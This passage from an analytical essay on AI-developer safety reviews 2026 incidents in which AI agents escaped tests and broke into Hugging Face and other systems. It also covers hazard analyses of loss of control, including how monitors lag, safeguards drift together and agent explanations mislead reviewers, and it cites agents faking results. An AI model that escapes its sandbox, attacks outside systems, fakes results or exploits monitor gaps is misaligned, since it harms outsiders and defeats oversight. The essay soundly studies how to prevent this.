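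When the on-call staff decided on 27 June that the test could continue, they had already traced the activity to agents in it, so poor communication does not explain their decision. The decision may have seemed reasonable because the models' task was to attack computer systems, so some suspicious activity was normal. It also resembles the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA.

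Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. It lost momentum early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, by which time the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI learnt that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

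This chronology relies on OpenAI's account. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the outside investigation, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour or the test. The investigation did not cover the company's response. The investigators took no payment, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. But they did not check when OpenAI's staff noticed the agents, or whom the staff told. In its account of the events in May, OpenAI does not identify the internal team or explain what the team did with its discovery.

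### Between a company and its contractors

There is no public evidence that anyone warned Anthropic before its models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests built by an outside partner. The partner controlled the network, while Anthropic controlled the models and had records of what they did. Jacques Leplat suggested that accidents are most likely where two controllers' areas meet, and this case fits, because each company could easily assume that the other had checked that the test network was isolated.

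The evidence stayed in Anthropic's records until OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. Treating messengers better would not have helped, because there was no messenger. A defender of the culture view could reply that a good culture includes a habit of searching for bad news, as in Karl Weick's high-reliability organisations, and that a company with that habit might have searched its records in April. The reply is fair, but it makes the two views hard to tell apart, because Leveson would also require regular searches of the records as a form of feedback.

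Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the New York Times story in DT Next. OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to notice such attacks too. The four companies have different leaders and histories, so one company's bad habits cannot explain all four cases. More likely, the industry tested powerful agents with controls designed for weaker ones and assumed that tests could not affect real systems.

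### From companies to outsiders

Information can also spread well within a company but not reach people outside it. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told the authorities. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. Cruise's representatives planned to play a video of the crash rather than describe it. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

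California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learnt of the dragging from another government agency, but Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It also found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They were right about that collision, which may have made it easier for them to overlook what they were leaving out. Cruise had staffed its test cars more cautiously than Uber, so a company that is careful about one danger can still be careless about another. Cruise's staff passed on the bad news within hours, so a survey that asked only whether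 employees could speak freely to one another might have given the company a good score.

A similar but less well-documented case occurred at OpenAI earlier in 2026, when a group of its agents took over a German wiki site. The incident closely resembled the later attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI did not disclose the takeover and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had disclosed another set of incidents, in which its agents probed US government websites during the summer.

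The table compares the delays in 2026. Some of the dates come from reports by Anadolu Agency, Reuters, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. A dash means the date is unclear.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest known incident | January | After 30 July | — | Early September |
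| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | After it began a search on about 23 July | — | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before it confirmed the incident, according to unnamed staff | — | By 7 September, after Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI told it who was responsible on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
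| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | — | — | By 25 September |
| An OpenAI model in training gains internet access | 20 September | When a monitor alerted staff | — | By 25 September |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of its responsibility and told the public the next day. Most of the delay in that case came before OpenAI knew. In the German case, if the unnamed employees are right, most of the delay came afterwards. Better monitoring would shorten only the delay before a company learns of an incident. New reporting deadlines could shorten the delay after that, but if they run only from when the company learns of the incident, they may also give it a reason not to look for one.

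OpenAI deserves only limited credit for its speed in July. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation, so it might soon have identified OpenAI by itself. The title of OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) was also gentle, describing the two companies as partners addressing a security incident without mentioning that OpenAI's agents had caused it. The German wiki case is a better test of candour, because no outsider seemed about to name OpenAI.

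The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so companies that have not searched would appear to have a better record. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its records and found more cases of agents breaking out of their intended limits during internal tests. CTech, citing Reuters, reports that one unnamed source said these cases were limited and no agent was believed to have left OpenAI's network. In September a further review found unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had missed at the time. Anthropic's search had a similar result.

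### How much of this is hindsight?

People judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had suffered harm. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

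Readers of OpenAI's technical report face the same difficulty. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI describes the same events more mildly, saying that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A reader who knows about the attack will naturally find the harsher description more convincing.

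The choice of cases creates a second distortion. Journalists and investigators look for warnings after an accident. If a tester feels uneasy about an update and the update turns out to be fine, nobody writes about it. A company could follow almost every good warning it received and still look reckless, because the public would hear mainly about the exceptions.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, of which 5 have a serious hidden fault. Its testers warn managers about 4 of the 5 faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones. The company releases them all. Investigators who study the 5 failures find that testers warned about 4 of them, and conclude that managers ignore their testers. But the managers received 23 warnings, and since 19 were false alarms, they could conclude with equal justification that the testers' warnings are usually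 wrong.

Even so, the managers were not necessarily right to ignore the warnings. Delaying all 23 updates would have stopped four bad releases, if each delay gave the company enough time to find any fault. That would be worthwhile if a bad release did more than about six times as much harm as a delay. Testing a chatbot update for another week or two does little harm compared with encouraging millions of people's anger and impulsive decisions, so OpenAI had good reason to delay the GPT-4o update even if its testers' unease was usually a false alarm. There was likewise good reason to pause the test on 27 June, since a pause would have done little harm and agents that were supposed to be isolated were already communicating.

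Some of the documented warnings are less vulnerable to this problem than others. The best are specific and were recorded before the event. The two employees' emails and the June alert meet both conditions. The emails described inadequate monitoring during tests, which was one of the main faults in July. The testers' comments on GPT-4o preceded the release but did not identify the fault. Recollections deserve the least weight. Reuters reported that a number of former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. People can easily feel unsurprised after the event, so this reaction adds little to the complaints that staff had made earlier.

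Companies have also heeded warnings. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. That decision became public because people were expecting the model. If researchers had persuaded OpenAI to drop an experiment that nobody outside the company had heard of, the public would probably never have learned of the decision. The known cases show that important warnings can fail at several points, but not how often this happens.

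### What records would settle it

To estimate how often a company heeds warnings, an investigator would need a list of all of them, including those about problems that never occurred. Each entry would record the predicted problem, when someone gave the warning, who received it, who decided how to respond, and why. Staff would have to write the entry before anyone knew the outcome, and later add whether the problem occurred. The list should also include alerts from automatic monitors, since two of the missed opportunities before the July attack began with such an alert.

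Such a list would allow comparisons that are now impossible. If problems followed 15 percent of the warnings that managers rejected and 14 percent of those they accepted but had not yet acted on, managers would be poor at telling serious warnings from trivial ones. If the figures were 1 percent and 30 percent, managers would be rather good at it, and the famous failures would be exceptions. The dates would also show where warnings were delayed. A company might find that warnings take three weeks to reach its executives, who then decide within an hour.

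The list could mislead as Edmondson's error counts did. Employees who expect a bad reaction will not make an entry, and managers who want a good score may encourage trivial warnings that are easy to accept. Anonymous surveys could help estimate what is missing, much as the Telos survey at Texas City revealed fears that BP's injury figures did not reflect. Reviewers could read a sample of the warnings without knowing how each case ended, which would reduce the bias that Caplan and his colleagues found. Legal protection would also affect how much staff are willing to write down.

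A company could test how it handles warnings without waiting for a real one. It could send its on-call staff a realistic simulated alert at night, then record how long the alert takes to reach someone who can stop the work and whether that person stops it. Such a drill wouldn't show whether executives would accept a costly delay to a release, but it would expose a gap like the one between OpenAI's on-call staff and its leaders.

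Public records still fall far short of this standard. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. That would improve the record of what agents did, but to learn what happened to the warnings, investigators would also have to read the messages that OpenAI's staff sent one another between 26 May and 7 July.

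## Does system-level analysis find hazards that other methods miss?

Searching staff messages can show where a warning stopped being passed on, but only after an accident. Proponents of the systems view think STPA and related methods can find the same weak points beforehand. If these methods find only what a careful manager would have noticed anyway, the systems view mainly provides terms for describing accidents. Several research groups have now tried the methods on AI.

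AI companies already look for hazards by testing what their models can do and how they tend to behave. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that the companies' safety frameworks also mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Engineers in other industries often use Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences. System-level analysis can easily find more organisational faults than model tests do, since nobody can discover an unfilled job by testing a model. Workshops and FMEA are harder to improve on, so comparing it with them is a stricter test.

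### A composite AI company

The most detailed attempt so far is by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied internal deployment, particularly agents that write and change a developer's own software. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. By that definition, a company that needs three hours to stop an agent has lost control if the agent's changes can cause serious harm in one hour, even if the agent obeys every order.

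Outsiders cannot watch a frontier developer at work, so the researchers constructed a generic one from public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on particular models, and laws in California and the European Union. Some of these sources described safeguards in detail. OpenAI's automated monitor covered about 99.9 percent of its internal coding work, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review. At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly 30 summaries of agents' activity a week. The researchers assumed that the generic developer had reasonable safeguards and asked which dangers would remain.

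The study used three methods. It did not estimate the risk numerically, because there is no accepted list of the steps that lead to a loss of control and no past catastrophe to count. It also did not use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), because FMEA starts from components that fail. Leaving out FMEA was reasonable, but it means the study can't show what FMEA would have found.

| Method | Question | Main result |
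|---|---|---|
| STECA | Does the written plan say who does what, and how they learn whether it worked? | About 50 gaps |
| STPA | How could each command become unsafe? | 22 unsafe control actions and 35 types of loss scenario |
| FRAM | Could ordinary variation in people's work add up to a hazard? | Four patterns |

### Gaps in the published plans

STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a way to check a plan before anyone builds the system. For each command in the plan, the analyst asks who gives it, what it acts on, what feedback the controller receives, and whether it could conflict with someone else's command. If the plan doesn't specify one of these, the analyst records a gap instead of guessing. The method suits outsiders because it needs only documents.

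AI developers do not publish a single plan of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources and reduced it to a table of 21 control relationships, in which they found about 50 gaps. They then looked for evidence of what happens in practice, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and labelled each of the plan's requirements as met, violated or unknown.

The sources described everyday safeguards in some detail. Most of the gaps there concerned quantities, for example whether a 30-minute delay is short enough given how fast agents act. There was much less information about who sets policy. Nobody was named to carry out four control actions:

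- maintain the rules on which sensitive resources a model may use
- assess the risk of a catastrophe from internal use, and write the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- report safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, if the threat is imminent, within 24 hours.

Someone at each company may well do all four, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. But they think the silence matters in itself, especially where the law imposes a duty, because outsiders should be able to check that someone is fulfilling it.

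The sources also did not name anyone who writes the policies that several automatic safeguards enforce. Suppose engineers repeatedly ask for exceptions, each letting an agent use one more database. A reviewer may be right to approve each request, but after 40 exceptions the agent can reach most of the company's data without anyone having decided that it should.

The documents also name an executive safety officer who can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no one named who has the power to narrow a deployment. In a company that worked like this, staff who wanted a model withdrawn would first have to find out who could make that decision.

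This finding is somewhat overstated. In the researchers' own table, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" how widely the company deploys a model when it makes scaling decisions. The actual gap is narrower, in that the documents don't name anyone who can withdraw a model already in use because staff have lost confidence in it. That is still a serious omission, since staff would need this decision most in an emergency.

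The plan combines documents from three developers, so a gap in it does not prove that any one of them has a gap in its rules. To find out, a company would have to repeat the exercise with its own records.

### Commands that come too late

For the STPA part of the study, the researchers drew a simple control structure with a safety team, a software engineer, a coding agent and the company's code, and examined seven commands. In one unsafe control action, the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen even if nothing breaks, because the company's procedure for reaching a decision is slow or because the safety team receives the warning late.

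Several of the 35 types of loss scenario concern the organisation. People may know the safe action but expect to be worse off for taking it. They may assume someone else is dealing with the problem. Repeated false alarms may make them slow to respond to a real one.

In a less obvious scenario, someone stops an agent that was working normally, and colleagues lose some trust in that person's judgement. The next time, the person hesitates to stop an agent, or others are slower to comply. Companies that tell engineers to stop agents on suspicion should therefore make sure a mistaken stop does not count against the engineer, as the US Navy did for sailors who halted flight operations.

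### Safeguards that weaken together

FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) starts from the fact that people and machines do things slightly earlier, faster or less precisely than the instructions assume, usually without harm. The analyst lists the main activities and describes each by up to six features: what starts it, what it produces, what must already be true, what it uses up, what regulates it, and its time limits. Two activities are connected if one produces something that starts, supplies or regulates the other. The analyst then asks what would happen if several connected activities were all close to the limit of acceptable variation at the same time.

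Carlucci and colleagues mapped six activities. In the four main ones, a developer gives work to an agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automatic checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring system looks for misbehaviour. In the other two, staff provide the computing infrastructure and set policy. The people who set policy regulate all four main activities, so if their standards slip, all four become looser at once. The monitoring system examines an agent's work after a session ends, so it may finish its check after reviewers have accepted the code.

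The main pattern in the FRAM analysis was *correlated drift*. Over weeks and months, exceptions to the rules accumulate. Staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to get more done and avoid pointless alerts, and they all reduce the margin of safety. Rasmussen's model of drift predicts something similar, but FRAM also identifies where to look, in this case at the policies that all the safeguards share.

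Dangerous changes are more likely to get through when safeguards weaken together. Suppose a company has three safeguards that each miss 10 percent of dangerous changes, and their mistakes are unrelated. One dangerous change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each safeguard weakens until it misses 30 percent, and their mistakes remain unrelated, 27 in 1,000 get through. If all three also start to miss the same changes, because one team has relaxed the rules for all of them, 300 in 1,000 get through. An inspector who looked at any single safeguard would see only that its miss rate had tripled.

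The other three patterns are more specific to AI:

- A company replaces one model with another overnight, but its monitoring still fits the old model.
- The agent writes so much of the company's code, tests and documentation that its own habits become the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code along with the code itself, and look for confirmation that the explanation is right.

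A company could cheaply test whether an agent's explanations cause reviewers to miss faults in code. It could plant faults in some code, hide the agent's explanation from half of the reviewers, and compare how many faults each half finds. The researchers doubt that more review time would solve the problem, because a good explanation can mislead even a careful reader.

They also considered two other patterns but dropped them, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was ordinary software quality control. They deserve credit for reporting this, because it shows that the method can suggest hazards that are rejected on closer examination.

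FRAM assumes that everyone and everything is trying to do the job under imperfect conditions, so it would not cover an AI agent that deliberately adapted to escape its monitors. None of the four patterns requires such an agent. FRAM also normally assumes that machines behave consistently, but the researchers had to set that assumption aside because AI agents behave inconsistently.

### An unplanned test

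Carlucci and colleagues published their study in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The study's predictions came before the attack, which is rare in this field, though the attack was not intended as a test of them.

Some of the researchers' scenarios appear to match real events. The researchers had found no named person with the power to pause a model already in use. OpenAI's promise in August to define who may pause work suggests that its rules had been unclear. In another scenario, a warning exists but never reaches the person who needs it. Something close to this happened at OpenAI after the 27 June alert about the agents' message board.

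However, a list of 35 scenario types covers most of the ways people can fail to stop an agent, so some of them would fit almost any incident. A match is therefore only weak evidence that the analysis predicts hazards well.

The study also missed the most important gap, OpenAI's weaker monitoring of its tests. The researchers knew that monitoring had gaps, but they had limited their study to agents that do coding work for the company.

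The researchers narrowed the study further by listing only six losses: intellectual property, ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and control over the company's own systems. Damage to another company's computers would count only if it harmed the developer's finances, reputation or legal standing. They chose this viewpoint to keep the analysis manageable. But every later step in STPA depends on the list of losses, so even a very thorough analyst will struggle to make up for an omission there. Listing harm to outsiders would have given the researchers a reason to ask what agents could reach beyond the company's network.

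### Hospitals, image generators and a surveillance system

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, asked whether engineers need to adapt STPA for AI. They chose three very different systems, none of which was an agent like those frontier developers now use.

| System | How the researchers learned about it |
|---|---|
| A statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies | One preliminary meeting with its developers, and a published paper |
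| A learning system, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses without a person's approval | Monthly meetings for eight months with two researchers, one of whom had worked on such systems |
| Image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, including developers and artists |

The lead author carried out all three analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. She identified 14 losses, from a baby's death to an artist's loss of creativity, and drew nine control diagrams. The team concluded that the four steps of STPA work for AI with some changes, and wrote a guide to applying them called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). For example, they advise analysts to consider that a model's abilities may change after an update and exceed what its safeguards can handle.

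The sepsis model is the clearest example of what system-level analysis can add. The software is an adviser if a hospital lets doctors ignore its warnings, but it is in effect a controller if the hospital requires them to act on those warnings, even though its code is the same. An accuracy test would give the same score in both hospitals. A doctor might also trust a warning too much or misunderstand it, and so misdiagnose a baby even though the model had passed its tests.

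Rismani and colleagues also found organisational hazards in the image generators' case. The analyst responsible for checking the training data might not have time to do so before the launch. The data scientists also gave that analyst no feedback, so the analyst could not know whether they had met the safety requirements.

These are real gaps in model testing, but they do not show that STPA finds more than other methods that consider people. Doctors have long worried about overreliance on machines, and a few experienced nurses in a workshop might well have raised it. The lead author compared her hazards with the research literature and asked experts about them, which makes the hazards more likely to be plausible but also means that many were probably known already.

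The team compared STPA directly with FMEA on image generators used in creative work. They judged STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that come from how a company organises its work. This is the most relevant comparison with a rival method, but the same team ran it and judged the result, so their expectations could have influenced the outcome.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to make STPA easier to use for AI. For each part of a control loop, such as the controller's beliefs or the feedback it receives, they wrote prompts to remind an analyst how AI could make it go wrong. They demonstrated the prompts on a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

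The prompts cover only a simple arrangement during normal operation. Barrett and colleagues left several harder cases for later, including systems with many agents, AI that modifies itself, and systems with no single controller. The prompts therefore don't yet cover the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents. It would be easy to test whether the prompts help by giving them to half of a group of analysts and comparing the two halves' results.

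Mylius applied STPA to safeguards for an agent that does research inside an AI company and found that pressure for research progress could conflict with security while security staff lacked the authority to enforce a stop.

All these studies come from a small group of connected researchers. Sean Fillingham worked on both the 2025 and the 2026 loss-of-control studies, and both teams thanked Mylius for his comments. Dobbe, who helped write PHASE, had argued since 2022 that AI needs this kind of analysis. There is nothing wrong with this in a young field, but the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion would be from people who expected the methods to fail.

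### Google's experience

The best evidence that STPA finds real faults comes from ordinary software. Google uses STPA on the systems that run its services. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain the method using a 2021 outage.

Google had a program that checked how much computing capacity each service used and reduced the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. An obvious unsafe control action was to cut a quota below what the service needed. Engineers had worked hard on the program's calculations but had paid less attention to the usage data it received. In 2021 the program received incorrect data about a critical service and calculated a quota that was much too small.

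As a safeguard, Google's system waited several weeks before cutting the quota, so that someone could intervene. But the safeguard failed for lack of feedback. The system did not notify anyone that a cut was pending, so nobody knew to intervene. It then cut the quota, and a major outage followed.

The USENIX article reports that Google has since used STPA on some of its most complex systems. Each analysis took weeks of engineering time, and together they revealed hundreds of scenarios that engineers could address before an outage. The analyses also showed that feedback was often less well understood than commands. Mylius quotes results from a pilot that Google published in 2021, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They identified defects that, if found earlier, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better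 Future with STPA*, claims that the method caught critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed.

Google's engineers can check the code to see whether a suspected flaw exists, which people working from public documents can't do. Still, all of this evidence comes from Google's own staff, and they don't describe a second team that spent the same weeks using the company's usual methods. The figure of four incidents depends on hindsight, and the hundreds of scenarios measure how much the analysts wrote down, not how many outages they prevented.

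The quota program also followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent may do something that nobody listed in advance. Google's experience is therefore more useful for organisational questions about AI, such as who should be told about a pending change, than for predicting what an agent will do.

### How much depends on the analyst

An analyst who uses STPA has to decide what counts as a loss, where the system ends and who its controllers are. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, but they have not measured how much the results would differ. Large differences between two teams' lists would mean that the findings depend at least as much on the team as on the company, while close agreement would be a reason to credit the method.

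Google's experience suggests that the analyst's skill matters a good deal. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a first class in which seven participants drew control structures for seven completely different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful feedback. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two Google engineers describe STPA as a process driven by people and say Google is adapting it to make it more practical. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists.

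Relying on public documents is another weakness, especially for FRAM, which normally requires the researcher to watch people work. Documents show how managers intend the work to happen. Without observation, correlated drift is a plausible guess, and Carlucci and colleagues say that companies still need to confirm it. Companies could do this by tracking the number and age of exceptions to the rules, the amount of code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and a response. Documents can also make a company look less safe than it is, for example when two engineers close a gap through an informal habit that nobody has written down.

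Language models helped with all three parts of the study. One proposed about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA analysis, and another instance grouped them into types. Models also helped read the written plan and suggested patterns for FRAM. The researchers reviewed the output and warned that this help could skew which hazards they considered. Reviewers can easily delete a bad suggestion, but they may not notice that the model left out a good one. The researchers' list of hazards includes an AI system influencing the criteria people use to evaluate it, and asking a language model how language models might escape control is a mild example of that.

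Finally, they did not rank the gaps or scenarios they found. Ranking would have required figures on how often each problem occurs and how much harm it does, and no such figures are public. Leaving them unranked was better than inventing numbers, but it gives a company about 50 gaps and 35 types of scenario with no basis for deciding which to address first. The totals are also hard to interpret, because a name missing from a document counts as much as a missing power to stop an agent.

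### A fair comparison

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of these methods with others on frontier AI. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results. A good comparison would be expensive to run but not especially hard to design.

A developer could recruit perhaps 20 teams of similar experience and assign them at random to STPA, FMEA, FRAM or an ordinary expert workshop. Every team would get the same documents, access to staff and number of hours. Several teams would have to use each method, so that a difference in skill between teams wasn't mistaken for a difference between methods. Each team would hand in a ranked list of hazards before learning anything about the results.

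It is harder to find out which hazards are real. One way is to test the methods on unpublished incidents. The developer would give the teams documents from before an incident without telling them what happened, so hindsight could not influence them. Judges who did not know which method had produced each list of hazards would then decide whether it described the fault specifically enough for someone to have fixed it. "A warning may arrive late" would not count, but "on-call staff can see alerts from tests and have no duty to tell the incident team" would. OpenAI and Anthropic both have enough unpublished incidents to try this.

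Researchers could also write the records of an invented company and plant faults in them, so that they would know exactly what there was to find. People with no stake in any of the methods would have to choose the faults, since it would be easy to pick ones that favour a particular method.

The score should include false leads and working time as well as the number of faults found. Suppose the company has 40 real faults. An STPA team lists 100 hazards, of which 24 are real, and a workshop lists 30, of which 18 are real. STPA finds a third more faults, but it also produces 76 false leads, compared with 12 from the workshop. The company would investigate about 11 extra false leads for each extra fault. STPA is worth the extra work if each lead takes an hour to check and one of the six extra faults would have let an agent attack another company. The workshop is the better choice if each lead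 takes a week and the six faults are trivial.

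## Can people inside a company stop a launch or a training run?

A list of hazards helps only if someone can act on it, and a formal right to act may not be enough. On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA wanted a written recommendation to launch from Thiokol. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it. His superior in Utah, Joseph Kilminster, signed and faxed it instead, and the shuttle flew the next morning. After McDonald told the presidential commission about the dispute, Thiokol took away much of his job, but it restored him after members of Congress objected.

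McDonald knew about the danger in time, but he lacked independence because a manager who wanted to satisfy NASA could sign in his place. He also had no assurance that he would keep his job after refusing to sign. A company can give someone the formal right to stop a launch without giving them the information, time, independence or job security they need to use it.

Job security matters because stopping a launch or training run also prevents the accident that would have shown the decision was right. Suppose an engineer believes a launch has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $500 million accident, while a delay would cost $10 million. The delay is worth it for the company because it avoids an expected loss of $50 million. But people will see the missed date and not the accident she may have prevented. If she keeps quiet, there is a 9 in 10 chance that nothing happens, and if there is an accident,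 she shares the blame with many colleagues.

People who hold the competition view expect formal rights to fail whenever using them would make the company fall behind a rival. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023 have tested that expectation.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had about as strong a formal right to stop a launch or a training run as a company can give. A non-profit controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

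On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman, and it soon offered jobs to his colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

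The directors controlled the company, but they could not stop its employees from doing the same work elsewhere. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so the employees could have gone on building similar models there, where the non-profit had no say. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. But money may not have been their main reason for opposing the dismissal. They complained in their letter that the board had produced no written evidence for its allegations, and people rarely follow an order that threatens their employer when nobody will explain it.

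The crisis is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous launch, because the directors were not trying to stop one. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that the old board had acted within its discretion. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

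Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, linked the distrust to safety in a May 2024 podcast. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, responded by pointing to WilmerHale's conclusion. If Toner is right, the board lacked the information it needed to stop ChatGPT's launch, long before it ran short of support.

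Although the employees had no formal right to choose their chief executive, they did so in five days. Staff who are hard to replace and willing to leave together could presumably use the same power against a launch. But nothing suggests these employees would have done so in 2023, when most of them wanted the company to carry on as before.

OpenAI has since given a safety committee of the non-profit's board the power to halt a release, under terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The committee has a narrower task than the old board did, and blocking one model is less likely to provoke a revolt than dismissing a popular chief executive. But the committee still depends on the company's staff to tell it what a model can do.

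### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to give the team, over the next four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised share. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

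The promise was also vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. It could mean reserving a fifth of the 2023 capacity for four years, or a fifth of one year's capacity spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the team would have 20 percent of the company's total in the first year and 2.5 percent in the fourth under the first reading. Under the second, it would start with 5 percent and end with about 0.6 percent.

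Leike had a senior title and a public commitment from his employer, but he had to ask for chips from people who also wanted them for products. NASA's technical warrant holders at least had their own budgets. Superalignment was a research team with no power to veto a release, so its fate is weak evidence about how well vetoes work. But a team without computing power can't run the experiments needed to support an objection.

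The two leaders could still resign and say why, though even that was risky at the time. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after her story.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge to pause

A written rule might hold better than one person's objection, but the company can withdraw it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain the best-known such rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped the promise in a rewrite of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause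 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic's main argument is that the world ends up less safe if one developer stops while its rivals keep going. When it announced the change, the company also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the strictest safeguards were probably more than any single company could achieve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training by itself.

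Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The Next Web concludes more broadly that the norm of pausing is fragile and that no one enforces it.

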